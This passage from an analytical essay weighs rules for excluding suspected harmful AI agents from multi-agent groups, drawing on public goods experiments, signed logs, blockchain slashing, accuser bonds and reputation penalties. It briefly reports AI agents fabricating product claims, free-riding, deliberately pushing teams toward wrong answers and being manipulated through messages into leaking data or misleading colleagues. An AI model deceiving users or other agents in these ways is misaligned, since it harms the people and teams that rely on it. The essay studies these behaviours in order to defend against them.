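Excluding even a harmful agent can leave a team worse off. Xie and colleagues compared removing a flagged agent with reminding it, over several messages, of its role and task. The attacker persistently argued for inferior answers that sounded reasonable. On knowledge and arithmetic questions, removal raised accuracy by around ten percentage points in several settings. On programming tasks, removal lowered accuracy in all three team structures, while reminders raised it by two to four points. Xie and colleagues suggest that programming tasks benefit from having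 more agents, so removing the attacker also deprived the team of a worker. In the rule, h should therefore be the harm an agent does minus the value of the useful work it still contributes.

### Whether sanctions improve behaviour

The rule counts only the damage a suspect would do itself. If exclusion also deters other agents, the case for it is stronger. Much of the evidence on deterrence comes from the public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation. In a common version, four players each get 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so contributors get back less than half of what they give, while the group gets 1.6 times as much. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute fully ends with 44.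 People typically give about half of their tokens at first and less in later rounds.

In experiments published in 2000 and 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players see what the others had contributed and then punish one another by paying to reduce someone else's earnings. The first experiment showed that punishment by peers sustains cooperation, according to *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a study of AI agents in similar games. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites the second as evidence that punishment increases cooperation.

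These results support sanctions more than they support excluding suspects early. The players paid to fine one another and did not expel anyone. They also knew what each person had contributed, whereas early exclusion is meant for cases where the group does not yet know who did what.

People will also choose to live with sanctions. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, players could join a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that allowed neither. By the final rounds, 93% chose the group with sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this experiment for teams of seven AI agents over 15 rounds. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

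| Players | Share choosing the sanctioning group | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments per 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 166 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 18.7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 71 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 60 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did but used almost no punishment. The threat of a fine may have helped even though fines were rare, but the agents could also earn rewards, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Joining the sanctioning group did not ensure cooperation. o3-mini joined it every time but contributed little more than half its tokens. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally contributed less than the others, and some wrote that contributing nothing would earn them more.

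The results from 2026 give less support for punishment. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested models that anyone can download in a game with and without costly punishment. Punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Teo found no gain from punishment at any size of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. In Teo's games, though, contributions held steady or rose over the rounds, so punishment had less of a decline to prevent.

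All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may respond differently. For now, there is much better evidence that exclusion stops a harmful agent from misleading others than that punishment makes other AI agents behave. Wrongful sanctions could weaken deterrence further.

### When an accuser can raise the probability

The main objection to the rule is that it takes the probability of harm as given, when an accuser can raise it. Under the rule, a group should exclude an agent when the odds that it is harmful are above v to h, or 1 to 50 in the illustration. Suppose careful vetting has brought an agent's probability of being harmful down to 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. A report multiplies those odds by how much more often harmful agents get such reports than honest ones do. If harmful agents get them twice as often, a single report raises the odds to 2 to 99,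 which is slightly above 1 to 50, so the group should exclude the agent.

A low threshold for exclusion gives great power to anyone who can file one believable report. The group can discount reports once it knows that some are false, but then it also discounts the true ones. If attackers file so many false reports that honest agents get reported as often as harmful ones, a report no longer changes the odds that an agent is harmful. Harmful agents could also benefit, because nobody would act on genuine complaints about them.

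The rule also considers one agent at a time, while an attacker can go after several. Suppose a team like those of Luo and colleagues has three honest agents and two attackers and decides by majority vote. If the attackers get one honest agent excluded, the vote is tied at two against two, and if they get a second excluded, they have a majority. That second agent was worth far more to the team than its share of the work, so a fixed v would understate the loss.

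Defenders of early action can reply that suspicion should lead to a mild, temporary limit rather than removal. The marketplace could restrict a suspected translation agent to small jobs and hold its payments for a day while someone reads the logs. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a related scheme by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which software monitors a market for signs of collusion and escalates the penalties.

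A mild limit considerably raises the threshold for full removal. Suppose the limit prevents 90% of the harm a harmful agent would do and reduces an honest agent's value by 20%, with v still at 1 and h at 50. Full removal would then prevent only 5 more units of harm and lose another 0.8 units of honest work, so it makes sense only if the probability that the agent is harmful exceeds 0.8/(0.8 + 5), or about 14%, instead of 2%. The report that doubled the vetted agent's odds would no longer be enough to justify removing it.

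This works only if the limit stops most of the harm. The warning labels in Ren and colleagues' network were mild, but they prevented far less fraud than removal did. With DeepSeek-V3, the fraudsters' success rate in private conversations even rose from 46% to 50%. Restricting what a suspect can do, such as how much money it can handle, is likely to work better than warning others.

Mild limits are also easier to trigger. In the illustration, imposing one is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 0.2/(0.2 + 45), or about 0.4%. Even the vetted agent, at 1%, is above that before anyone has reported it, so the marketplace should restrict every agent until it has earned more trust. That may be a sensible way to treat newcomers, and it doesn't involve an accuser. But an attacker can keep an established agent restricted by filing a new report whenever the last limit expires, and if the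 marketplace treats each earlier limit as a further sign of guilt, a few false reports will still get the agent removed.

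## The case for excluding only on evidence that cannot be forged

If anyone can file a believable report, honest agents may be reported as often as harmful ones. A stricter rule would ignore bare reports and exclude an agent only on transferable evidence, which a third party can check without trusting the accuser. The rules must ensure that an honest agent never produces such evidence against itself and that nobody else can produce it either. An agent that follows the protocol (the group's fixed rules for exchanging messages) and keeps its keys safe then can't be framed. Flooding the group with false reports also stops working, because the group ignores reports without proof, however many an attacker files.

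### Two contradictory messages

Most evidence that cannot be forged relies on digital signatures. An agent signs its messages with a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. If someone changes a word, the check fails.

Suppose the invented marketplace has an evaluator agent that decides whether sellers get paid, and the rules allow one ruling per job. The evaluator sends the seller a signed message that job 418 passed, and sends the buyer a signed message that it failed. Each message looks proper by itself, but once the seller and buyer compare them, anyone can check the signatures and job numbers and conclude that the evaluator broke the rule. That conclusion doesn't depend on who collected the messages or what that person has against the evaluator.

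An accuser can't fabricate the pair of signed rulings. An honest evaluator signs only one ruling on job 418, so the accuser would have to sign the other without the evaluator's private key, which is practically impossible with a sound signature scheme. Three buyers were enough to remove the translation agent, but extra buyer accounts don't help an accuser forge a signature.

The rule needs careful wording because an honest agent can sign two conflicting messages. If evaluators may correct a mistaken ruling, two different rulings on job 418 don't prove misconduct unless each has a version number. An honest agent must also remember what it has signed. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, prove that an AI agent that signs two different messages for the same step of the same task is malicious, except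 with negligible probability. But their proof assumes that every honest agent keeps a record of the steps it has accepted. If an owner restores an agent and its record from an hour-old backup, the agent could sign a second message in good faith.

### Logs that others can replay

An agent can also break a rule without contradicting itself to any one person. For example, a computer with 10 units of storage to lend might grant 8 units to one client and 5 to another. Each client sees a valid grant, and only someone who knows about both grants can tell that the computer has promised 13 units.

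Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system that can prove this kind of misconduct in a network of computers, or "nodes", whose owners may not trust each other. Each node logs every message it sends and receives. Each log entry has a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

h_k = H(h_{k−1} || s_k || t_k || H(c_k))

Here H is the hash function, || is concatenation, and s_k, t_k and c_k are the entry's number, type and content. If a node changes an old entry, every later hash changes.

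With each message, a node sends a signed copy of its latest hash, which commits it to everything it has logged. The recipient acknowledges the message with its own signed hash. A node therefore can't rewrite its history. It also can't log a message it never received, because it would need the sender's signature.

The storage lender could still keep two logs and show each client a different one. To prevent this, PeerReview gives every node a set of witnesses, which are other nodes that collect its signed hashes and request a single log containing all of them, which a node with two logs can't supply. The witnesses then replay the log by starting a reference copy of the node's software from a recorded state, feeding it the logged inputs, and comparing its outputs with the log. If the node granted storage where the reference copy would have refused, the witnesses have a proof that anyone can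 check by running the same replay.

Nodes treat another node as exposed if they have such a proof, and as suspected if it has only failed to acknowledge a message or answer a challenge. Exposure is permanent, while suspicion ends when the node responds. Honest nodes can refuse to deal with a suspected node, so an honest node with a bad connection may be cut off for a while. But it can restore its standing by answering, without waiting nine days for a person to read the logs.

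Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees. Completeness means that when misconduct affects an honest node, every honest node eventually exposes, or permanently suspects, at least one of the faulty nodes involved. Accuracy means that no honest node ever exposes or permanently suspects another honest node.

If all of a node's witnesses are corrupt, they can cover up its misconduct, but they can't convict an honest node, because the other nodes check the proof for themselves. In a vote, a corrupt majority could both protect a guilty node and convict an honest one.

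In the strict version, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes. For example, if up to 100 nodes in a group of 1,000 are faulty, each node needs 100 witnesses to be certain of having an honest one. If the group accepts a 1% risk that some node gets only faulty witnesses, five randomly chosen witnesses per node are enough. But this assumes the faulty share stays at 10%, so an attacker must not be able to add Sybil identities freely.

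Signed records could have cleared the translation agent in the opening case, whether the file converter dropped the clauses or a competitor invented the complaints. If the agent had signed each file on delivery, and the marketplace had signed a receipt for the same file, anyone could have seen that the clauses were there when the agent handed the file over.

### Slashing

Some blockchains automatically impose large fines on members who sign contradictory messages. In a proof-of-stake blockchain such as Ethereum, members called validators put down a deposit and vote on which transactions are final. If a validator signs certain contradictory votes, the network takes some or all of its deposit, which is known as slashing.

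*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes an early design for Ethereum with only two offences. Each vote links an earlier checkpoint in the chain to a later one. A validator must not sign two different votes whose later checkpoints are at the same height, meaning the same position in the sequence. It also must not sign two votes where the span of one surrounds the span of the other, such as 3 to 8 and 4 to 6. The two signed votes are all the evidence a judge needs. An earlier version had four offences, but Buterin and Griffith dropped two so that nobody would have to consult the state of the chain to decide whether a validator was guilty.

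Anyone can submit the evidence and collect a small finder's fee, and the offending validator loses its whole deposit. Validators who leave must wait about four months for their money, so they can't cheat and withdraw it before someone finds the proof. Buterin and Griffith also show that the network cannot finalise two conflicting histories unless validators holding at least a third of all deposits commit one of the two offences. The most serious attack therefore always produces evidence against those validators. Attackers can't forge such evidence, but they may be able to suppress it if they control which transactions enter the chain.

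Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, has argued for harsh penalties once there is clear proof against one party: "Kick them as hard as you can", he advised in IBTimes UK's *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin examines the rewards and punishments of crypto-economics*. But two conflicting signatures prove only that someone signed both with the same key, not that the key's owner meant to cheat. Suppose a careful operator sets up a backup machine with the same key. The main machine slows down, the backup starts, and both vote for a few minutes. If they sign different votes for the same height, the operator has produced genuine proof against itself without any attacker.

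Ethereum as later built is more lenient towards isolated mistakes. According to eth2book.info's *Technical Overview*, the Bellatrix upgrade set the initial penalty at 1/32 of a validator's balance, or at most 1 ETH. A second penalty follows 18 days later and depends on how much stake the network slashed in the 18 days before and after the validator's slashing. The total penalty is therefore relatively small for one operator's mistake but can be far larger for a mass violation that might be an attack.

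This is less reassuring if many honest validators make the same mistake together. A bug in a widely used validator program could get all its users slashed at once, and eth2book.info warns that they would lose much more than users of a less popular program with the same bug. AI agents would run a similar risk because so many are copies. One faulty update could make hundreds of them sign contradictory messages at once, and a penalty that rises with the number of offenders would then be highest for agents that had not broken the rules deliberately.

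An operator with a good excuse may have nobody to explain it to. Alston (2024), in *Comparing Slashing Penalties on Proof-of-Stake Networks*, examined the seventy largest such networks and found that human judgement plays a role in the penalties only in limited cases.

An AI agent may also be worse than a validator at keeping a key safe, since a message can persuade it to hand over private data, as in Microsoft Research's wallet test. An owner can reduce this danger by keeping the key in a separate program that the language model cannot read. If that program also blocks the signing of two different messages for the same job, it prevents the backup mistake, provided both machines use it.

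### Why silence proves nothing

*The Fault Detection Problem* divides the faults of networked computers into four classes and shows that only two are detectable: commission faults, in which a node sends a message that a correct node would not send, and omission faults, in which a node fails to send a message that a correct node would. But detecting an omission does not establish who caused it.

Suppose the translation agent owes a buyer a file by 5 p.m., and at 5:01 the buyer reports that nothing has come. The agent may never have sent it, the buyer may have received it and be lying, or the network may have been slow. A third party who was not watching the connection cannot tell which happened. Buterin calls this "speaker-listener fault equivalence", because a speaker who stays silent looks just like a listener who pretends not to hear. If the marketplace excluded sellers for missing files,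 any buyer could frame a seller, and excluding buyers instead would let any seller do the same to them.

In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel describe such disputes as "he-said-she-said situations". PeerReview handles them by giving the message to the recipient's witnesses, who pass it on. The recipient clears itself by accepting the message, even if it claims never to have seen it. This delivers the file but does not establish who caused the delay, and the buyer may have no use for the file by 6 p.m. A node that ignores messages but never sends a wrong one can at worst be suspected.

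Laws and colleagues blame both agents when an exchange fails. If a task misses its deadline, their system names the last agent known to have passed it on and the agent that should have received it. If one agent rejects another's message for an invalid signature, the system also names both, since the sender may have sent a bad message or the recipient may be lying about a good one. Laws and colleagues expect a malicious agent to stand out over time because it will keep appearing in these pairs, while honest agents build up clean records with everyone else.

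An attacker with several identities could reverse that pattern. Suppose it runs ten agents, and each sends one badly signed message to the same honest agent, which correctly rejects all ten. The honest agent now appears in ten suspicious pairs, while each of the attacker's agents appears in only one. Laws and colleagues rule out this attack in their analysis by assuming that malicious agents do not collude, but it remains possible in an open marketplace. Their result on missed deadlines also assumes that messages between honest agents always arrive and that honest agents always act in time, so an honest agent that crashed at the wrong moment could be mistaken for a malicious one.

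Blockchains can spread the loss among validators instead of choosing a culprit. In a scheme described in *Discouragement Attacks* (Buterin, 2018), if 10 of 100 validators' votes are missing, each of the other 90 earns 10% less. A majority therefore loses money if it shuts out a minority, but validators can also reduce honest validators' earnings by staying silent. The griefing factor measures how cheaply they can do this.

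The marketplace could settle many disputes about delivery by sending every file through its own server and keeping receipts. Buyers and sellers would then have to trust whoever runs the server.

### Misconduct that no replay can catch

Replay works poorly for language models because PeerReview needs software that always gives the same output for the same input, and a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. If a witness reran the translation agent on the same contract, it might well get different wording, and the difference would look like proof against an honest agent. The agent could record its random choices, but the witness would still need the same model and a set-up that reproduced its calculations exactly. Companies that sell access to their models are unlikely to give every witness a copy.

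A group could replay only the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that limits how much an agent can spend, and treat the model's output as an outside input. Witnesses could then prove that an agent had paid out more than its limit, but not that it had given bad advice. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a similar problem with a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. The station may keep its log correctly, and others can discover the error only by checking other sources, such as nearby stations or a satellite image.

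A proof also covers only what the rules spell out. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage network whose members declare how much space they will contribute. If members may declare zero, nobody can prove that a freeloader broke the rules, but if the rules set a minimum, a member's refusal to store that much can be proved. The marketplace could likewise require every numbered clause of a contract to appear in the translation. A program could then check for missing clauses, but a complete translation that misstates who owes what would still pass.

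This is a serious gap, because much of the harm language-model agents can do comes from persuasive but misleading text. In Ren and colleagues' simulated social network, signed messages would prove what the fraudsters wrote to their victims, but someone would still have to decide whether it was fraud.

### Signed records for AI agents

Laws and colleagues' system, the Verified Execution Trace, adapts signed logs to AI agents run by different owners. Each agent does the part of a task it can and hands the rest to another. Every signed message includes the work done, the work left, the sender and recipient, the user's deadline and list of permitted agents, and a hash of the previous message. The user receives the whole chain at the end and can give it to an auditor. Signing and checking take negligible time compared with running the models.

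The table shows which kinds of misconduct the records cover.

| Misconduct | Evidence | Whom the auditor blames |
|---|---|---|
| Two different messages for the same step | Both signed messages | The signer |
| Changing the user's deadline or list of permitted agents | The signed message | The signer |
| Sending an invalid signature, or falsely claiming to have received one | The rejected message | Sender and recipient |
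| Dropping a task | The missed deadline | Last known sender and intended recipient |
| Wrong answers, wasteful delegation or requests for private data | A language model's reading of the records | One agent |

The auditor has proof against a single agent only when it blames the signer. Laws and colleagues tested 13 kinds of attack on teams of four agents with one malicious member, using OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol for both the agents and the auditor. Signature and hash checks caught four kinds while the task was still running, but each time they implicated an honest agent along with the malicious one.

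For the other nine, a language model read the records and named a culprit. It named the right agent in 83% of cases when the attacker had passed on a false intermediate result, and in 92% to 100% for the other attacks. Since each team had only one malicious agent, every wrong answer blamed an honest one. The model was also instructed to assume that an attack had happened, and every test record contained one. The results therefore don't show how often it would blame an honest agent for an ordinary failure, and judging misconduct from transcripts is different from checking a signature.

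The records are useful when an attacker gets an honest agent to do the damage. In one test, the malicious agent instructed an honest colleague to return a wrong answer to the user, and the auditor named the malicious agent in 99% of cases. The instruction was in the same signed chain as the answer, so the auditor could see where the instruction came from. A similar chain would have helped the "onboarding buddy" in Microsoft Research's test.

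But if the instruction arrives through an unsigned web page or email, the chain of signatures begins with the agent that was tricked. Its signature on the harmful message is genuine, so a judge who looks only at signatures would exclude it. The agent's owner could produce the page or email in its defence, but a dishonest owner could forge one to excuse deliberate misconduct.

Signed records also depend on knowing which agent holds which key. Laws et al. assume that every public key belongs to a known agent, but Reid et al. list agent identity standards among the gaps in current infrastructure. Whitewashing also remains possible if the owner of a guilty agent can register a new key, so losing a deposit may deter misconduct better than losing the identity.

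A group that excludes agents only on proof must tolerate the harm done by agents it can't prove guilty. In the earlier illustration, the marketplace would need proof against at least four of its five harmful agents before the honest agents' work outweighed the remaining harm. Proof may also come too late. PeerReview detects a fault only after it has affected an honest node, and Haeberlen and colleagues accept that this is not enough when the damage is irreversible, such as when a node deletes every copy of a file.

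A group could combine the two approaches by reserving permanent exclusion for misconduct it can prove and using temporary limits for everything else. Nobody could then get an honest agent permanently removed by lying about it, though repeated false reports could still keep it restricted.

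## The case for making accusers pay for false reports

Accusers keep filing false reports because they risk almost nothing by doing so. Defenders of a third view would let anyone accuse anyone but penalize those whose accusations turn out to be wrong. The accuser could post a bond, a deposit it loses if the judge rejects the report, share the accused's loss, or risk its own membership. Unlike a rule that demands unforgeable proof, this approach allows complaints about fraud and bad advice, which a signature can't settle.

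### What a rejected accusation costs

Suppose the invented marketplace freezes the translation agent while examining a report against it, and the agent loses 30 in sales. The marketplace then correctly rejects the report and keeps the accuser's bond of 10, but the agent has still lost three times as much as the accuser. This ratio of the victim's loss to the attacker's is called the griefing factor, and it is infinite if the attack costs the attacker nothing.

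The marketplace could give the forfeited bond to the wrongly accused agent, which would reduce the agent's loss to 20 and the factor to 2. To bring the factor down to 1, the bond would have to be 30 if the marketplace keeps it, but only 15 if the agent gets it. A shorter freeze would also lower the factor.

Designers find the measure useful because they can calculate it without knowing why someone attacks. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, a mathematical study from the blockchain arbitration group Kleros, notes that attackers may have outside interests the designer can't see, and that some "trolls" will accept small losses just to hurt others. A low factor won't stop a troll, but it limits how much damage they can do with a given budget.

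When a judge can't tell which of two parties is at fault, no design can push the factor below 1 for both. Suppose the marketplace fines the seller 15 and the buyer 5 when a file goes missing. A buyer who pretends not to have received the file then loses 5 to make the seller lose 15, a factor of 3. For a seller who withholds the file, the factor is a third. The two factors are always reciprocals, so making one smaller makes the other larger.

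Even a perfect judge leaves room for griefing if judging takes time. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and reports the results to it. When reported results conflict, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum then checks. An attacker who is certain to lose can still stake money on a false result and delay the outcome by using all the time allowed for each move. In Kleros's own courts, a losing party can give up the appeal fee to postpone the final decision. Some blockchain-based lists of approved entries have the same weakness, since anyone willing to lose a deposit can challenge a valid entry and delay it.

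### Losses that pay off later

An attacker may also accept losses now to gain more later. In what Buterin calls a discouragement attack, it makes validating a blockchain unprofitable for others until some of them leave. Each remaining validator may then earn more, and an attacker who wants to take over the network has fewer honest validators to outvote.

Suppose 100 validators share a daily reward of 100 under the scheme in which everyone earns less when votes are missing. An attacker who controls half of them shuts out two honest validators. Each validator still taking part now earns 0.98 instead of 1, so the attacker loses 1, the two victims lose 2, and the other 48 honest validators lose a total of 0.96. The honest validators together lose 2.96 to the attacker's 1, so the griefing factor is almost 3. It falls towards 2 as the attacker shuts out more validators.

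These figures don't include the effect of validators leaving. If the total reward is fixed, each departure raises everyone else's share. In one version of Buterin's model, where the number of willing validators rises in proportion to the reward, those who stay recover half of what each victim lost. If victims lose 6 each and the attacker loses 2 per validator, every remaining validator, including the attacker's, gets 3 back. The attacker ends up 1 ahead per validator, and the remaining victims end up 3 behind. More generally, the attack is profitable when the fraction of the victims' loss that is recovered is larger than one divided by the griefing factor.

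A competitor could do much the same in the marketplace. Suppose it files one false report a week against the translation agent, and each report costs the competitor 10 and the agent 30. If the agent normally earns 25 a week, its owners may give up after a month. By then the competitor has spent 40, which it recovers in five weeks if it picks up customers worth 8 a week. The marketplace rejected every report, and a reviewer who looked at the cases one at a time would find nothing wrong.

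Buterin suggests slowing departures so that an attack takes longer and costs more, but he considers none of his defences perfect. A marketplace can hardly stop firms from leaving. It could instead raise the bond each time it rejects a report about the same agent, whichever account filed it, so that switching accounts wouldn't help the attacker. But the owner of a harmful agent could then file a few hopeless complaints against its own agent to make genuine ones too expensive.

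### How large a bond should be

A bond has to be large enough to stop false accusers and small enough that honest ones still report. Suppose a false accuser gains G if the judge believes it, which happens with probability w, and otherwise loses its bond B. On average it gains wG − (1 − w)B. A false report therefore doesn't pay when

B > wG/(1 − w).

An honest reporter gains r if the report succeeds, perhaps because it no longer has to deal with the harmful agent, and the chance of success is s. Reporting is worthwhile for it as long as

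B < sr/(1 − s).

With w = 0.2, G = 100, s = 0.7 and r = 20, the bond must be more than 25 and less than about 47. If w rises to 0.4, the minimum rises to about 67, which is above the maximum, so no bond can deter the false accuser without also deterring the honest one. The next table shows how the workable range depends on the judge, with G and r unchanged. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance that a false report succeeds (w) | Honest reports succeed 60% of the time | 70% | 90% |
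|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 to 30 | 11 to 47 | 11 to 180 |
| 0.2 | 25 to 30 | 25 to 47 | 25 to 180 |
| 0.3 | none | 43 to 47 | 43 to 180 |
| 0.4 | none | none | 67 to 180 |

In this example, a false accuser stands to gain five times as much as an honest one. A workable bond therefore exists only if the odds that a true report succeeds, s/(1 − s), are more than five times the odds that a false one does. If s is 0.7, no bond works once w, the chance that a false report succeeds, passes about 0.32. A group that uses bonds therefore still needs a judge that is good at telling true reports from false ones.

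The minimum bond of 25 also depends on a rejected report earning the accuser nothing. If the translation agent loses 30 in sales during a freeze and half of those sales go to the competitor that reported it, the competitor gains 15 even when its report is rejected. The minimum bond then rises to 40.

When no bond is workable any longer, a reward for successful reports can make a range of bonds workable again. At w = 0.4, a reward of 20 encourages false accusers too, but it helps honest ones more because they succeed more often. The bond can then be anywhere from 80 to about 93. However, a reporter must then risk at least 80 over a problem that causes it a loss of 20. And if the reward comes out of the fine, an honest agent convicted by mistake pays its false accuser.

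### Accusers who give up their own place

Some designs exclude the accuser along with the accused. Clulow and Moore proposed this in *Suicide for the Common Good* (2006) for ad hoc networks, where wireless devices ("nodes") connect to one another without a central operator. A node that detects misbehaviour broadcasts a signed note naming itself and the node it accuses. The other nodes check the signature and cut both of them off. The scheme requires no vote or evidence, because a node that gives up its own place is presumably honest.

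A false accuser can therefore take at most one honest node with it. Moore, Clulow and colleagues (2007) point out in *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* that under voting, attackers with enough votes in one area can expel every honest node there. They also address "flypaper" attacks, in which a bad node misbehaves in plain view so that several honest nodes sacrifice themselves to remove it. In their solution, each node waits a random time before accusing, and the network accepts only the earliest accusation. But if an attacker can split the network into parts that can't communicate, one bad node can still remove an honest node in each part.

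The scheme works only under fairly narrow conditions. The attacker must value keeping a node in the network more than removing an honest one, and honest nodes must value the network more than their own place in it. Clulow and Moore think the second condition is reasonable when one organisation owns all the nodes, as with sensors on a battlefield. Firms in a marketplace are unlikely to meet it, because they would have to close their own businesses to remove a fraud.

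An even bigger problem arises when new identities are easy to create. Moore and colleagues assume that something else keeps Sybil identities out, such as a cost of entry, and they warn that an attacker can use low-value nodes to remove high-value ones. An owner loses almost nothing by sacrificing a buyer account opened that morning to remove a translation agent with two years of ratings. Clulow and Moore suggest that a group could require two accusers to give up their places for each member they remove, but the owner would then need to sacrifice only two new accounts instead of one.

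Honest accusers can also wait for someone else to make the sacrifice. *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) studies cars that exchange road warnings, where an attacker might report ice that isn't there to clear the road for itself. A car that notices the lie can do nothing, vote to remove the attacker at a small loss to itself, or give up its own temporary identity along with the attacker's. If the harm stays the same however long the attacker remains, each car does best to wait for the others. In simulations of this case, no attacker was ever removed, because the cars whose turn came last had already driven out of range. The cars acted earlier when the harm grew with time.

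Raya and colleagues then simulated 303 vehicles in Manhattan, with 5% to 30% of them acting as colluding attackers. They compared self-sacrifice with a rule requiring five votes and with RevoGame, a protocol that chooses between waiting, voting and self-sacrifice according to their costs. Self-sacrifice removed most attackers, but it also removed many more honest cars than RevoGame and had the highest total cost. The five-vote rule protected honest cars well when there were few attackers, but it was slow and became much less effective as the number of attackers grew.

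This is partly because self-sacrifice penalizes true accusers as much as false ones. With every correct accusation, the network loses an honest member, usually one that was good at detecting attackers. A bond avoids this because the accuser gets it back when the judge upholds the report.

### What happened when complaints became cheaper

Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other after a sale, and each rating appeared immediately, so a seller who received a negative rating could retaliate with one. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers left a rating 87% of the time if the buyer had already done so, and 51% of the time otherwise. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did.

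Shared annoyance over a bad sale wouldn't explain why the order of the ratings matters so much. The timing also suggests retaliation. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own typically did so within a day. When only the buyer complained, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to rate first, which made retaliation impossible.

In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings because, it said, buyers feared retaliation. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (2018) that the overall quality of the market improved after the change. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers with relatively poor ratings tended to get better ones afterwards, though still not as good as other sellers' ratings. In both accounts, reducing the risk of complaining was good for the market.

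This weakens the case for making accusers pay, but it isn't a test of bonds. A seller could retaliate against a true complaint as easily as a false one, whereas an accuser who posts a bond loses no money if the judge upholds the report. Abuse by buyers was also a minor problem on eBay. Bolton and colleagues heard anecdotes about buyers who used ratings to blackmail sellers, but did not consider this the main difficulty. Abuse might be much worse in a market where complaints are free and one owner can open dozens of buyer accounts for a few cents each.

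eBay also let the two sides agree to withdraw their ratings, which gave a seller another reason to retaliate, since it then had something to trade. In a later laboratory experiment, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, found that the option to withdraw negative ratings made conflicts worse and ratings less honest. A group that lets accusers and accused settle privately should expect some of the accused to file counter-accusations for the same reason.

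### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

A platform can also leave accusers alone and ignore as many complaints as an honest seller would normally get. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed such a rule, called CARP, for markets where AI agents write the product listings. The platform never learns whether a listing is true and sees only how many buyers complain. After each round, the seller's reputation falls by

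P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the share that the platform tolerates, r is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. In the experiment, satisfied buyers complained by mistake about 5% of the time, and τ was 7.5%. The platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, provided that nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

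The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because buyers examine their claims less carefully and the same lie produces fewer complaints. With λ at 3.6, the penalty for a given excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with a reputation of zero.

Yang and colleagues tested CARP in simulated markets of 30 AI sellers, using real product catalogues and four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Even when told to be honest, sellers invented between 63% and 80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under each of three established ways of scoring complaints, and 91% under a flat penalty. When Yang and colleagues removed the tolerance from CARP, honest sellers kept 89%.

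The penalty by itself hardly changed how much the sellers lied. They became more honest only when software also gave them a note after their score fell, telling them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what they had changed. When the note stayed in memory, the share of invented claims fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A marketplace can't put such a note into agents that other firms run. Without the note, CARP would protect buyers mainly by reducing the sales of sellers that keep lying.

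CARP's tolerance handles honest mistakes better than coordinated false complaints. Yang and colleagues tested it against sellers that kept their lies just under the limit, but left colluding merchants for future work. Suppose an honest seller has 200 buyers, 10 of whom complain by mistake. A competitor needs six fake buyers with complaints to push the share above 7.5%. If the seller has 20 buyers and one mistaken complaint, one fake complaint is enough. CARP's extra severity for trusted sellers then helps the attacker, because fake buyers complain just as often about a seller with an excellent reputation, and each complaint above the limit harms that seller more.

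### Who can afford to accuse

A rich attacker can lose a bond of 40 every week, while a poor witness, such as a two-person firm, may not have the money or may not dare to risk it on a 70% chance of success. Raising the bond to deter the rich attacker silences more of the poor witnesses. Even a truthful witness who can afford the bond might have only a 30% chance of convincing the judge if the proof is in another firm's logs. With r still at 20, such a witness would report only if the bond were below about 9, far under the 25 needed to stop the false accuser.

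Witnesses could share the bond. Moore and colleagues describe something similar for nodes that are unsure of what they saw. The nodes pool their suspicions in a "suicide pact", and a weighted draw can decide which of them makes the sacrifice. In the marketplace, five buyers defrauded by the same agent could together risk five times as much as one, or up to about 233 with the values used earlier. An attacker with five Sybil accounts is no better off sharing, because it pays all five shares itself and still gains only 100. But the buyers have to find one another first, and each may prefer to let the other four pay.

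The case for bonds also depends on the accuser being responsible for the accusation. In Microsoft Research's smear test, Bob's owner would have lost the bond for an accusation that the attacker had planned, and the attacker would have harmed two honest agents instead of one. A spending limit that requires the owner's approval for each bond might prevent this, but it would slow reports.

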